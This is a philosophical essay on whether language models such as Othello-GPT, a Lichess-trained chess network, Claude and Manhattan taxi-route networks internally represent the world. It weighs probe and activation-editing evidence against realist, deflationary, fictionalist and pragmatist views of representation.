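The pattern may be no cleaner in Othello-GPT's activations than in its behaviour. The behaviour contains hardly any noise, whereas Li and colleagues' best probes misread about one square per board. But the activations provide more detail than the predictions for a single turn. Many different boards allow the same legal moves, so those predictions don't determine the colours of many discs, while the probes recover nearly all of them.

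In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein describe two ways an accurate probe could mislead. The probe might work out the board by itself from a stored list of moves, which was also Mitchell's initial worry. Or the network might have a board, but the probe might read some other trace of the same information that the network never uses. In either case, editing what the probe reads should not produce the moves that the edited board requires. Li and colleagues' edits did produce them, even for boards that legal play can't reach, so it is hard to argue that the edits worked by rewriting a stored list of past moves.

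Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the board meets a condition Fodor set in 1975, that representations must have causal powers. They argue that language models meet this and all four of the other conditions they collect from rival theories of representation. Those four are that representations carry information, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from some process of selection.

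### The queen that comes out early

Dennett had argued with Fodor about inner states long before *Real Patterns*. In "A Cure for the Common Code", a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought* reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), he repeats a chess program designer's remark that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from the computation as a whole. Dennett saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between people's beliefs and their brain processes than in the program.

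Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a program can follow a rule without containing it, provided that consulting the rule is not a step in its operation. He accepted this for the queen but not for the board. A chess program computes over actual and possible positions, so on his theory it must have explicit states that stand for them.

Neither of them had trained networks in mind, but their exchange helps explain what a decoded board is. If the remark about the queen is true, a programmer could not make it false by editing any single item in the program. They would have to change how the program values mobility or searches for moves, which would also change much else about its play. In Othello-GPT, a researcher can edit the board one square at a time, and anyone who knows the rules can work out the consequences in advance. The board is therefore like the data structures that Dennett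 agreed the chess program contained, and he could accept realism about it without taking back what he said about the queen.

For the same reason, realism about the board does not imply realism about beliefs. To believe that E6 is black, Othello-GPT would need more than an internal state that tracks E6, because on most theories beliefs combine with desires to produce action. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore treat representation and belief as separate questions, and answer only the first with confidence. They think that whether language models have beliefs depends on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal. They find the evidence from models playing strategic games suggestive but inconclusive. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games does not even favour good moves over bad ones, so its play gives no reason to attribute a desire to it.

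### What it takes to use a board

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out more exactly what the evidence has to show. A state $R$ of a system $S$ represents a feature $z$ if it meets four conditions:

1. $R$ carries information about $z$.
2. $S$ can exploit that information.
3. Exploiting it enables $S$ to behave robustly in matters that involve $z$.
4. $R$ plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

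Information here means mutual information, $I(R,z) = H(R) - H(R \mid z)$, where $H$ is entropy, which we used earlier to measure how many bits it takes to record the exceptions in Dennett's frames. The mutual information only has to be above zero, and even an Othello network with random weights meets this condition. Yetman relies on the other conditions to avoid counting almost everything as a representation. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink that the printer had in stock, but nobody uses that information to find their way, so the map does not represent the ink.

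Behaviour alone cannot show that a system meets these conditions. In one of Yetman's examples, a driver called Maha is asked to collect her children from school, starting from a place she has never driven there from, and she brings them home. She may have used a map, in her head or on her phone. She may also have tried every street in turn, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school. We can only tell by looking at how she found the way. In a network, probes give evidence about the first two conditions and interventions about the last two. Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT's board meets all four.

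Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar verdict with three arguments. One is that linear probes are enough to read the board. A network could have encoded the same information in a much more tangled form, so the orderly format is evidence against the jet-stream comparison. It is also good evidence that later layers could easily use the board, though it doesn't show that they do. Another argument is that the directions for neighbouring squares lie next to each other. Beckmann and Queloz repeated this analysis with linear probes and got a clearer grid than Li and colleagues had, but they acknowledge that they did not test whether the network relies on the layout. Their case therefore depends mostly on the remaining argument, that editing the board changes the moves.

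Even the edits don't show that the network always uses the board. Nanda and colleagues found that it relies on the board less towards the end of a game, when almost every empty square is a legal move and the network can often select a move before it has finished computing the board. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a warning that networks may track the state of the world only when no shortcut is available.

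Such mixed cases fit the account in Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), which applies Dennett's test to what a network has learned about its subject. On this account, a network understands something to the extent that its internal model captures real patterns in it and yields reliable predictions. Freeborn expects that most networks have a "fractured" understanding, made up of pieces that each work locally, with few general principles to unite them. A realist can accept that Othello-GPT's understanding is fractured and still hold that the board is one of the pieces.

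### A chess network that moves onto an occupied square

Li and colleagues made their successful edits on a network trained on random games. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a network would form an equally usable board from games played by people. He trained a network on 16 million chess games from the website Lichess, as plain text, one character at a time. The larger of two versions had 16 layers and 50 million weights, and 99.8% of its moves were legal.

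A chess square has 13 possible states, since it can be empty or hold any of six kinds of piece in either colour. Linear probes identified the right state for 99.6% of squares, an error of about one square in every four positions. On a network with random weights, they were right for 74.7%. Chess suits Fodor's demand better than Othello does, because the network imitates players of very different strengths and little can be inferred from its choice of a move about where the other pieces are. The activations contain a far cleaner record of the position than anyone could gather from those choices.

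Karvonen intervened by finding a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on C2, and subtracting the probe's direction for "my pawn on C2" from the activations, while leaving the text of the game unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked them against both the real board and a board without the piece.

| 16-layer network | Legal on the real board | Legal on the edited board |
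|---|---|---|
| Without the edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The rise from 40.5% to 92.0% overstates the case for the realist reading. Karvonen chose to remove a piece that the network was about to move, so without the edit the network often moved a piece that was no longer on the edited board. An edit that only discouraged moves from C2 would have produced much of the increase.

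The difference between 92.0% and 85.4% is harder to explain away, because it implies that at least 6.6% of the moves after the edit were legal on the edited board and illegal on the real one. Without the edit, only about 0.1% of the network's moves were illegal. Karvonen's example is a queen that moves from D3 to C2, where the pawn still stands on the real board. That move would make sense if the edit led the network to treat C2 as empty, but not if it only discouraged the pawn from moving.

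However, the edit also made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct. Yetman notes that the same activations may carry several kinds of information, so an edit aimed at one may alter others. A partial remedy, which Yetman takes from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, is to run probes for the other features after the edit and check whether their readings have stayed the same. By that standard, Karvonen's edit only partly succeeded. Even if an edit leaves the output unchanged, the edited state may still have a role, because the network may have a second route to the same output.

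### Player skill, and levers in general

Karvonen also found that player skill, which is not part of the board state, could be decoded from the chess network's activations. A probe classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a network with random weights. Information about skill would help the network predict human moves, since weak and strong players choose differently.

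To test whether the network used this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference to the activations during play. Against the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest setting, the network's win rate from the normal starting position rose only slightly, from 69.6% to 72.3%. When each game began with 20 random moves, it rose from 16.7% to 43.2%, and subtracting the difference instead cut it to 5.9%. A likely explanation is that the random moves resembled weak play, and the network continued in the same style.

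This complicates the lesson of the queen. Playing badly when the game so far looks bad sounds like a tendency of the whole system, yet there turned out to be a direction to edit. Someone could try the same method on the queen by comparing activations from games in which it comes out early with those from games in which it stays at home. Adding the difference might well make the network bring its queen out early. But that would show only that the added direction affects play, not that the network contained the thought that it should bring its queen out early.

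The board edits are different because their effect depends on the rest of the position. Taking the pawn off C2 lets a queen on D3 move there in one game, and in another it opens the diagonal for a queen on D1. The rules of chess determine which result is appropriate in each game. This dependence on the position is much better evidence of a state that works as a record of C2.

The skill direction also shows how much a successful edit can leave open about what a state represents. The direction might represent the fact that the players in this game are strong, or something more like an instruction to play well. On either reading, adding it should improve the moves. Yetman's four conditions are meant only for states that are supposed to fit the world, so they cannot be used to decide whether this is such a state.

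### Unspoken steps in Claude

Board games are small, closed worlds, but *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, reports similar interventions on full-scale language models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers computed a direction in the activations that tends to make the model say that word, immediately or later. They averaged across 1,000 varied prompts so that the direction would not depend on any one context. Then they looked for words that were active inside the model but appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

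One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" was active in the middle layers, although the model answered "8" directly. When the researchers replaced the "spider" component with "ant", the answer became "6". They repeated this with 50 questions that need an unspoken intermediate step, replacing that step with a random alternative of the same kind. The answer that fitted the alternative became the most probable in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

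The direction for "spider" might contain a little of "8", in which case the edit would only be a roundabout way of changing the answer. To check, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two edits worked. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, as expected if the model first arrives at "spider" and then uses it to find the number of legs.

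Another experiment tested the same edit on several kinds of question. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, its language and its continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer to each. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. The results for numbers were especially poor. But where a swap works, it is difficult to see it as controlling only one particular output. Othello-GPT can't provide this kind of evidence, because it uses its board only to choose the next move.

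Another result in the same study limits what realists can claim. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was active inside it whatever the task. After the researchers swapped this internal "Spanish" for "French", the model called the passage French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The results were similar across eight passages. The model therefore has information about the language that the edit did not reach, and it uses that information when it writes. A state can be readable in every task but used in only some, so the claim that "the model uses its representation of the language" needs to specify which state and which task.

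### Wrong about what?

A successful intervention shows that later layers respond to a state much as they would if it recorded the thing in question. Showing that the state is about that thing takes a further argument. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, distinguishes whether later processing is sensitive to the internal structure from whether the system succeeds at its task because that structure matches the world. The usual interventions test only for sensitivity.

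What counts as success depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland but right about what people write. Williams argues that the model's training determines which kind of accuracy matters. Training on next-word prediction rewards probable text, whereas training on human ratings can reward true answers because they are true. Even a model trained only to predict text might track geography to do so, so only an experiment can settle what a given internal state is for. Researchers would have to weaken the state's match with geography and its match with word statistics separately, and see which change harms the model's performance more.

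Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They pushed two models' internal coordinates for cities away from the true ones, and the models became worse at naming the country a city is in. Williams points out that the researchers scored the answers against the facts, although the models had learned only to predict text, and did not test the rival match with word statistics. Williams considers it an open empirical question whether text-only models represent the world in this way.

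Othello-GPT is poorly suited to such a test. In random games, a move's probability depends on whether it is legal, and that depends only on the board, so nothing can spoil the match with the board while preserving the match with the statistics. The two are easier to separate in human chess, and Karvonen's figures are at least relevant. When the internal board stopped matching the real one, the share of moves that were legal in the actual game fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, and some of the illegal moves were those that a false record of C2 would produce. A realist can then explain the queen's move to C2 by saying that the network represented the occupied square as empty.

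For that explanation to be literally true, there has to be a standard by which the state was wrong. Beckmann and Queloz mention one candidate, taken from Mollo and Millière. Training is a form of selection, so it can give a state the function of tracking something, and a state that fails to perform that function is in error. Goldstein and Levinstein also count training as a suitable selection process. But training compared only the network's predictions with the next item in the text, never an internal state with a board, and a state that tracked C2 survived because it improved those predictions. A realist has to say that this indirect selection is enough, as it may be for animals, whose inner states natural selection tests only through their behavior.

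Yetman avoids the difficulty by not requiring that a representation be capable of error. Accuracy alone does not explain success, since a map that is right only about the highways will serve a driver who never leaves them, and a perfect map will mislead someone who holds it upside down. Leaving out the requirement makes Yetman's conclusion easier to defend, but also weaker than it sounds. Enactivists deny content, and meeting all four of Yetman's conditions would not settle whether a network has any. Yetman also takes no position on how content is determined, or on whether a language model's states concern the world or only text.

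That last question is especially hard to answer for random Othello games, because a program generated the lists of moves and nobody played them on a board. The state that probes read as "E6 is black" could be about a value in that program's memory, a position in the abstract game, or just the moves that may come next. Editing E6 has the same effect on the network's predictions whichever of these is right.

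## The instrumentalist reading: representation as the theorist's tool

The edits to E6 work equally well whatever the internal state is about, so an instrumentalist can conclude that nothing about Othello-GPT settles what that state represents. Researchers talk of a board because doing so helps them explain and predict what the network does, and for an instrumentalist that is enough to justify it. Philosophers who accept this still disagree about whether the sentence "the network represents E6 as black" is true.

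### Egan's gloss

In *How to think about mental content*, Egan (2014) separates a representation's vehicle, the physical state that has causal effects, from its content, what that state means. Her simplest example is a device that adds. The device goes into one physical state for each of two numbers and then into a third state. It is an adder if some mapping from its states to numbers always takes the third state to the sum of the numbers assigned to the first two. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* divides this mapping into two steps. A realisation function, $f_R$, picks out the physical states that matter to how the device works. An interpretation function, $f_I$, then gives each of those states a meaning.

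A probe on Othello-GPT combines both steps. Its weights pick out the combinations of the 512 activations that matter, as $f_R$ does, and its output labels ("black", "white" and "empty") supply the meanings, as $f_I$ does. Relabeling the outputs 0, 1 and 2 would not change the weights, and the same edits would still work.

Egan finds two kinds of content in theories of how the mind computes. One is mathematical content, the numbers and vectors that the states of a computing system stand for. In David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage of processing takes the light intensities across the retinal image and computes how sharply they change. Marr identified this stage by the mathematical function it computes, the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The same mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of the auditory system. In Shadmehr and Wise's theory of reaching, the brain subtracts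 the position of the hand from the position of the target. A mariner who knows the way from home port to both the ship and a treasure can use the same subtraction to find the course from the ship to the treasure.

Theorists of vision also say that some states represent edges in the scene. Egan calls this cognitive content and assigns it to an "intentional gloss", an informal commentary outside the theory proper. The gloss connects the mathematics with the ability the theorist set out to explain, such as seeing what is where.

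Her main reason is that nothing in nature seems to fix a single cognitive content. When a certain state occurs in a frog's visual system, the frog flicks out its tongue. A biologist who wants to explain the frog's place in its habitat may say that the state means "fly", while someone who studies how frog vision works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Egan sees no further fact that would make one of them right. She makes the same point with an imagined mechanism that tracks edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an exact duplicate tracks shadows, which help the creatures there to see. A textbook for both planets has to introduce the word "edgedow" to cover the two cases, but the new word doesn't help readers on Earth who want to know how they see edges.

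Othello-GPT suits Egan's account unusually well because an Othello position is close to a mathematical object. Without the board and the discs, it is an array of 64 entries, each with three possible values, and a rule for updating them. Egan could say that the network computes this array from a sequence of symbols, and that one direction in its activations carries the value of one entry. "The network represents E6 as black" would then be a gloss for people who know the game. The word "black" is itself partly a translation, since linear probes work best when they classify squares as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white.

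The gloss also explains how a state can be mistaken. In poor light, a shadow may trigger the edge detector, and we say that it has mistaken a shadow for an edge. The detector has computed the same function as always, and is mistaken only relative to the task of seeing what is where. Similarly, after an edit to E6, the later layers perform their usual arithmetic on different numbers. The network has the colour of E6 wrong if the task is to make a legal move in the actual game, but right if the task is to make a legal move on the edited board.

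Egan extended the account to everyday talk of beliefs in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she denies that any special relation has to hold between a state and what it is about. She holds that the same state could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, explains the book's comparison with measurement. Just as an object at 20°C has no number inside it, a person who believes that it is raining need not have anything inside them with the structure of the sentence "it is raining".

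Orlandi replies that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe. It would be strange if "believes that it is raining" referred to whatever makes someone laugh uncontrollably. And our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing. This is a fair point about E6 too, because the uncertainty about a state's content is real but narrow. The state could be about a value in memory, a disc in an abstract game or a set of likely moves, but it doesn't mean that E6 is white or that D3 is black on any of these readings.

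### Finding a vehicle without a meaning

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that Egan can keep the gloss out of the theory. Neuroscientists look for a vehicle by searching for activity that correlates with something they already have in mind, such as the onset of a cue. They provisionally take the activity to represent that thing, and then revise the vehicle and its content together. They may first take the vehicle to be how often a cell fires, and later the timing of its signals or the activity of a whole population of cells. Mace and Roskies argue that if contents guide the search at every stage, placing them outside the theory is only a verbal manoeuvre. They expect Egan's position to collapse into either pragmatism about both vehicles and contents or realism about both.

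Probes are an even clearer case than neurons. Li and colleagues trained theirs on the true boards, and nobody would have found the direction for E6 by looking at the activations alone. A commenter on Egan's summary raised a similar objection. Egan agreed that theorists begin with an ability they describe in terms of meaning, but denied that their explanation must mention meaning too. She also allows content to serve as a temporary placeholder. For example, Marr could call a structure an EDGE before specifying the processes that would use it.

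This reply seems good but limited. Once researchers have the direction for E6, they can state its role in terms of arrays and sums, but they still need the correspondence between directions and entries in the array. A bare list of directions and their measured effects would be far longer and would not help anyone predict the effect of an untried edit. Egan can accept this, because her theory proper includes reliable correlations between internal states and their surroundings. She leaves out only the claim that the correspondence amounts to meaning. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* argues that if such a modest view of content is right, radical enactivists are entitled to conclude that some cognition has no content.

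### A fiction or an idealised model

Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, examined the more drastic proposal that scientists who talk about representations in the brain are using a convenient fiction. What they say is not literally true, but it can be correct within the fiction, as it is correct within Conan Doyle's stories that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. Fictionalists hope to keep a useful way of talking without having to explain how a physical state could mean anything. Sprevak did not endorse the view. He objected that it does not avoid the problem of explaining meaning in natural terms, and that fictional representations can't play the explanatory role that cognitive science gives them.

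A fictionalist would say that "the network represents E6 as black" is false of Othello-GPT but correct in the story researchers tell about it. In the same position, "the network represents E6 as white" would be incorrect even in the story. Something must explain the difference, and the obvious candidate is a pattern of activations that correlates with black discs on E6 and leads to moves that suit a black disc there. A fictionalist who describes that pattern has already given much of what a realist would use to explain content. This may be one reason to share Sprevak's doubt that fictionalism avoids having to do so.

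In one respect, fictionalism is easier to defend for networks than for people. If no human thought had content, it would be hard to see how anyone could make up a story. A fictionalist about networks avoids this problem, because people made up the story about Othello-GPT and the fictionalist can allow that human thoughts have content.

Coelho Mollo stays closer to realism with a view called deflationary realism. On this view, our model of representation comes from public examples, such as maps and sentences. Cognitive scientists extend it to the inside of a system because they have something similar to explain there. Like many scientific models, it is idealised and fits only in part. *From Explanatory Success to Cautious Realism* defends the same attitude, arguing that an idealised model can still capture central features of how cognition works.

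For a deflationary realist, then, "the network represents E6 as black" could be true to a good approximation, and the interesting work is finding where the approximation fails. A player can turn over one disc on a wooden board without touching the rest, but in a network all the squares share the same activations, and Karvonen's edit to one pawn in the chess network made the record of the other pawns less distinct. Othello-GPT also relies on its internal board less towards the end of the game, whereas a player looks at the same board throughout. These mismatches don't make the description a fiction, just as the attraction between real molecules doesn't make the ideal gas law one.

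### The pragmatist's question

In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) ask when it is reasonable to attribute mental states to a language model. They draw on Dennett's intentional stance and on Rorty, who held that talk of mental states needs no justification beyond helping a community achieve its goals.

Van Dijk and colleagues use the same reasoning against John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following rule books. Searle expects readers to agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that if a Chinese speaker took over and gave the same answers, nobody outside would notice. They conclude that we cannot observe "real" understanding in other people either, and that we should ask what we gain by attributing it. A user may gain a good deal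 from saying that a chatbot has confused one thing with another, because this suggests what to type next. Engineers landing a rover on Mars would gain more from a physical model. Scientists may have reasons to avoid attributing understanding, for example if it fits badly with other theories they accept.

On this approach, whether to say "the network represents E6 as black" depends on who is speaking and why. Someone playing against Othello-GPT has little use for the sentence, because they can see the disc on the board and the network almost always plays moves consistent with it. But the sentence is very useful to a researcher who is about to change the activations, because it implies which moves should become legal or illegal after the edit.

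The argument from the Chinese room is less convincing for a network than for a person, since researchers can look inside the network and test whether it tracks an Othello board. So our inability to observe something from outside is not a good reason to stop asking what is there. Van Dijk and colleagues would not object to such tests. They cite the Othello findings as evidence that networks learn more than surface statistics from their training data, and they see no conflict between studying activations and attributing mental states for practical reasons.

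### If you can edit it, is it real?

The edits are hard to explain if the board is only a useful way of talking. There are endless ways to change 512 numbers, and it is unclear why a fiction would help researchers find one that makes the network treat E6 as black. A nautical chart is a tool too, but it keeps ships off the rocks because it marks the rocks where they actually are. Orlandi similarly asks why Egan's mappings succeed in capturing how a system works and predicting what it does. Realists answer that the system really does contain states with those contents.

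An argument in Ian Hacking's *Representing and Intervening* (1983) seems to support the realist. Hacking held that once we can use an unobservable thing to investigate something else, we can be sure it exists without accepting any particular theory of it. Physicists had sprayed electrons onto a supercooled ball of niobium to change its electric charge, and Hacking concluded that if electrons can be sprayed, they are real.

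*Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson, 2025) examines two attempts to apply this argument to the brain. Bence Nanay appeals to experiments in which people adjust their reach for an object after experimenters change its size or position. Drayson replies that the experimenters manipulated the object and only inferred that a representation had changed as a result. Thomson and Piccinini have a better example. When experimenters electrically stimulated clusters of monkey neurons that respond to motion in one direction, the monkeys moved their eyes in that direction more often.

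Editing Othello-GPT is more like stimulating the monkeys' neurons than like moving the object, because Li and colleagues changed the activations and left the list of moves alone. They also met Hacking's condition that an entity must serve as a tool for studying something else, since they flipped squares one at a time to find which ones a predicted move depended on.

Drayson doesn't think even the monkey experiment proves that neural representations exist. Someone who rejects them can agree that the stimulation moved the monkeys' eyes. The experimenters manipulated the activity of some neurons. Instruments can detect electrical activity but not meaning, so it takes a theory of content to say that this activity represents motion. In Drayson's view, the case for neural representations therefore still depends on whether the theories that include them are the best available, a dependence that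 Hacking's argument was supposed to remove. Drayson discusses only organisms, but an instrumentalist can likewise say that the researchers who studied Othello-GPT edited a vector, meaning a list of numbers, rather than a content.

The instrumentalist can add that a successful edit is one more successful prediction. Theorists who described the network as representing a board could already predict its moves in ordinary games, and now they can also predict its moves after an edit. If the earlier predictions did not prove that the description was literally true, the new ones will not prove it either.

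Researchers can edit only the numbers in a network's vectors, but this leaves open whether those numbers have content. Similarly, someone who redraws a road on a map changes only ink, but the map may now be wrong because of how people use it.

Calling the edit "one more prediction" also understates the evidence. Unlike a correct prediction about an ordinary game, a successful edit is evidence that the network contains a definite structure, a set of individually adjustable values that later layers combine according to the rules of Othello. An instrumentalist who denies that this structure exists can't explain how the researchers knew what to change. Egan, a realist about vehicles, would have no reason to deny it. A fictionalist can accept it too, but then the structure explains why the edits work and the fiction adds nothing to the explanation. This is close to Sprevak's complaint about explanatory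 role.

So Hacking's argument gives good grounds for realism about the vehicles but doesn't settle the dispute about content. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) also separate these two questions. Like Mollo and Millière, they look to a history of selection to explain when a state is correct or incorrect.

Given such a theory, they suggest a further test that uses the system's own mistakes. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the activations, and editing them to read "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. The same test would suit Othello-GPT's rare illegal moves, which are more common just after a pass, when the network could easily misrepresent which discs belong to which player. If correcting the internal board in those positions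 produced legal moves, it would be much more natural to say that the network had been wrong about the board. Egan could still say that it was wrong only relative to the task of playing legally.

### Where Dennett disagrees, and whether it matters to an experiment

Dennett would not call the board a fiction, since it passes the test that the centre of his lost socks fails. But a fictionalist can expect the same result as Dennett from every edit and still refuse to call the description true, so no experiment could decide between the two views.

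Dennett differs from Coelho Mollo mainly in where he starts. His intentional stance begins with a rational agent, while deflationary realism begins with public representations such as maps. This could affect which experiments people think of running. Someone guided by the comparison with maps will test whether one square can change without disturbing the others, and whether several processes consult the same record. The intentional stance leads instead to checking whether the moves make sense for a player with certain beliefs and aims, which is a poor guide to a network trained on random games. If the results were disappointing, supporters of either view could keep it by saying that the model is more idealised, or the pattern noisier, than they had thought.

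The disagreement with the pragmatists has more practical consequences. Van Dijk and colleagues list consolation and a sense of relationship among the possible benefits of treating a language model as a companion, though they don't recommend such uses. Consolation is irrelevant to Dennett's test, which is about prediction. Experimenters could ask one group of people to predict a chatbot's replies by attributing beliefs to it, and another group to predict them without attributing beliefs. If attributing beliefs comforted people but didn't improve their predictions, it would have pragmatic value without picking out a real pattern.

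Egan says her view differs from Dennett's because vehicles play their causal roles whether or not anyone interprets them. Dennett's test can't separate her theory from her gloss, because an array of 64 values and a board of 64 squares shorten the record equally well. But Egan and Dennett would interpret some experimental results differently. For Egan, a theory involves representations only if it identifies internal states that can carry the contents. Dennett doesn't require this, as his example of the chess program and its queen shows. Suppose researchers trained another network to make legal moves as reliably as Othello-GPT, searched it thoroughly, and found no internal states that tracked the squares. Egan's gloss would have no vehicles to apply to, but for Dennett the board would still be a real pattern in the network's moves.

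## Whether the pattern lies in the behaviour or in the mechanism

Dennett looks for beliefs in what people do, whereas researchers who use probes look inside the system. With Othello-GPT, both kinds of evidence suggested that the network represented the board. With a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, they conflicted. One group of researchers studied the directions it gave and concluded that it had no coherent map of the city. Two years later, another group examined the same network's activations and found a largely accurate map.

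### A map rebuilt from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used a public record of taxi pick-ups and drop-offs. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, each labelled with one of eight compass directions. A training example gives the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north, northwest, north, east", followed by a marker that ends the trip. It doesn't name the intersections along the way, so finding the taxi's position requires following the turns, much as a reader of an Othello record has to replay the flips.

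They generated three kinds of routes and trained a separate network on each. The first kind were the shortest possible routes, the second were the shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third were random walks. The random-walk network had 1.5 billion weights and learned from 91 million routes.

All three networks did well on the usual tests. The turn they rated most probable was legal more than 99% of the time, meaning that a street left the current intersection in that direction. Linear probes identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of start and destination.

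Vafa and colleagues then tried to rebuild the city's map from 6,400 routes that the random-walk network had generated. Their procedure keeps the real intersections and uses real streets wherever a route fits them. It adds a made-up street only when the network gives a direction that no real street follows, and it picks the one that lets the rest of the route fit the real city for as long as possible. The resulting map was a tangle, with streets labelled northwest that ran east and others that could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers relabelled turns at random in correct routes, at the network's own error rate, the rebuilt map was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional random errors would not have produced the tangle.

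The networks also handled detours badly. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the turns a network chose with other legal ones. When they replaced one turn in ten at random, the network trained on shortest routes completed a valid trip only 8% of the time. The random-walk network was much more robust, completing 74% of trips when they replaced three turns in four at random, and 51% when they always substituted the legal turn it had rated least likely. Someone with a correct map who kept track of their position would have completed every trip.

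### The compression test

A program can make legal moves at a high rate without tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and a thousand rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but more than 99% of its choices are legal because columns are rarely full. By Dennett's test, this program does not track the board, since "it picks a column at random" predicts its moves as well as any description that mentions the discs, and is shorter. Random choice would be legal much less often in Manhattan. An intersection there has slightly more than two exits on average, so a random choice among eight directions would be legal only about a quarter of the time.

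To find out more, one has to look beyond the next move. A result in the theory of formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, implies that in a system with finitely many states and no redundant ones, any two states differ in at least one sequence of moves, which is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long. Conversely, if two routes lead to the same place, exactly the same continuations should be legal after both. The compression test checks this second requirement:

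1. Choose a current intersection and a destination.
2. Find two different routes of equal length that lead to that intersection.
3. Give the network one route and let it generate 30 continuations, using only turns to which it gives a probability above 1%.
4. Give it the other route and check whether it also gives every turn in those continuations a probability above 1%.
5. Pass the pair only if every turn in all 30 continuations clears the threshold.

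A companion test measures whether the network distinguishes between two different starting places. A continuation distinguishes them if it is legal from one and illegal from the other. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of continuations the network treats as distinguishing that really are. Vafa and colleagues ran both tests on the taxi networks and on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks.

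| Network | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, shortest routes with noise | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network almost always treats different places differently, but half the time it also treats one place as two. It scores 1.00 on compression when the test looks only one turn ahead, so it fails only when the test looks further along the route.

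The Othello network trained on random games passes, which agrees with what Li and colleagues found inside it. The championship network's score of zero is harder to interpret because that network learned from human games, and Karvonen's work on a chess network had already shown that earlier moves carry information about the players' skill. A network that tracks the board perfectly might therefore fail the test because it gives the same move different probabilities after openings that suggest different levels of skill.

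### Positions that allow the same moves

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), suggests what a network might have instead of a full record of the state. It examined how networks generalise when trained on a new task. The researchers assigned each Othello position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained a network briefly on 100 examples, and recorded its answers for other move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of random labels. If the network relies on the board, two sequences that lead to the same position should get the same answer, and different positions should often get different answers.

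On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same position alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. The same architecture with random starting weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on Othello did not increase the network's tendency to use the board, and it made the network more likely to treat different positions alike.

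The networks were worse at telling two positions apart when both allowed the same legal moves, scoring 0.46, compared with 0.63 when the legal moves differed. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board, and found that when the board was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. They concluded that the networks recover enough of the board to work out which moves are legal next, and often no more.

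Their own results include some evidence for the opposing view. When they trained the network to report which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that started from random weights. Learning Othello had clearly given the network something useful for answering a question about the whole board.

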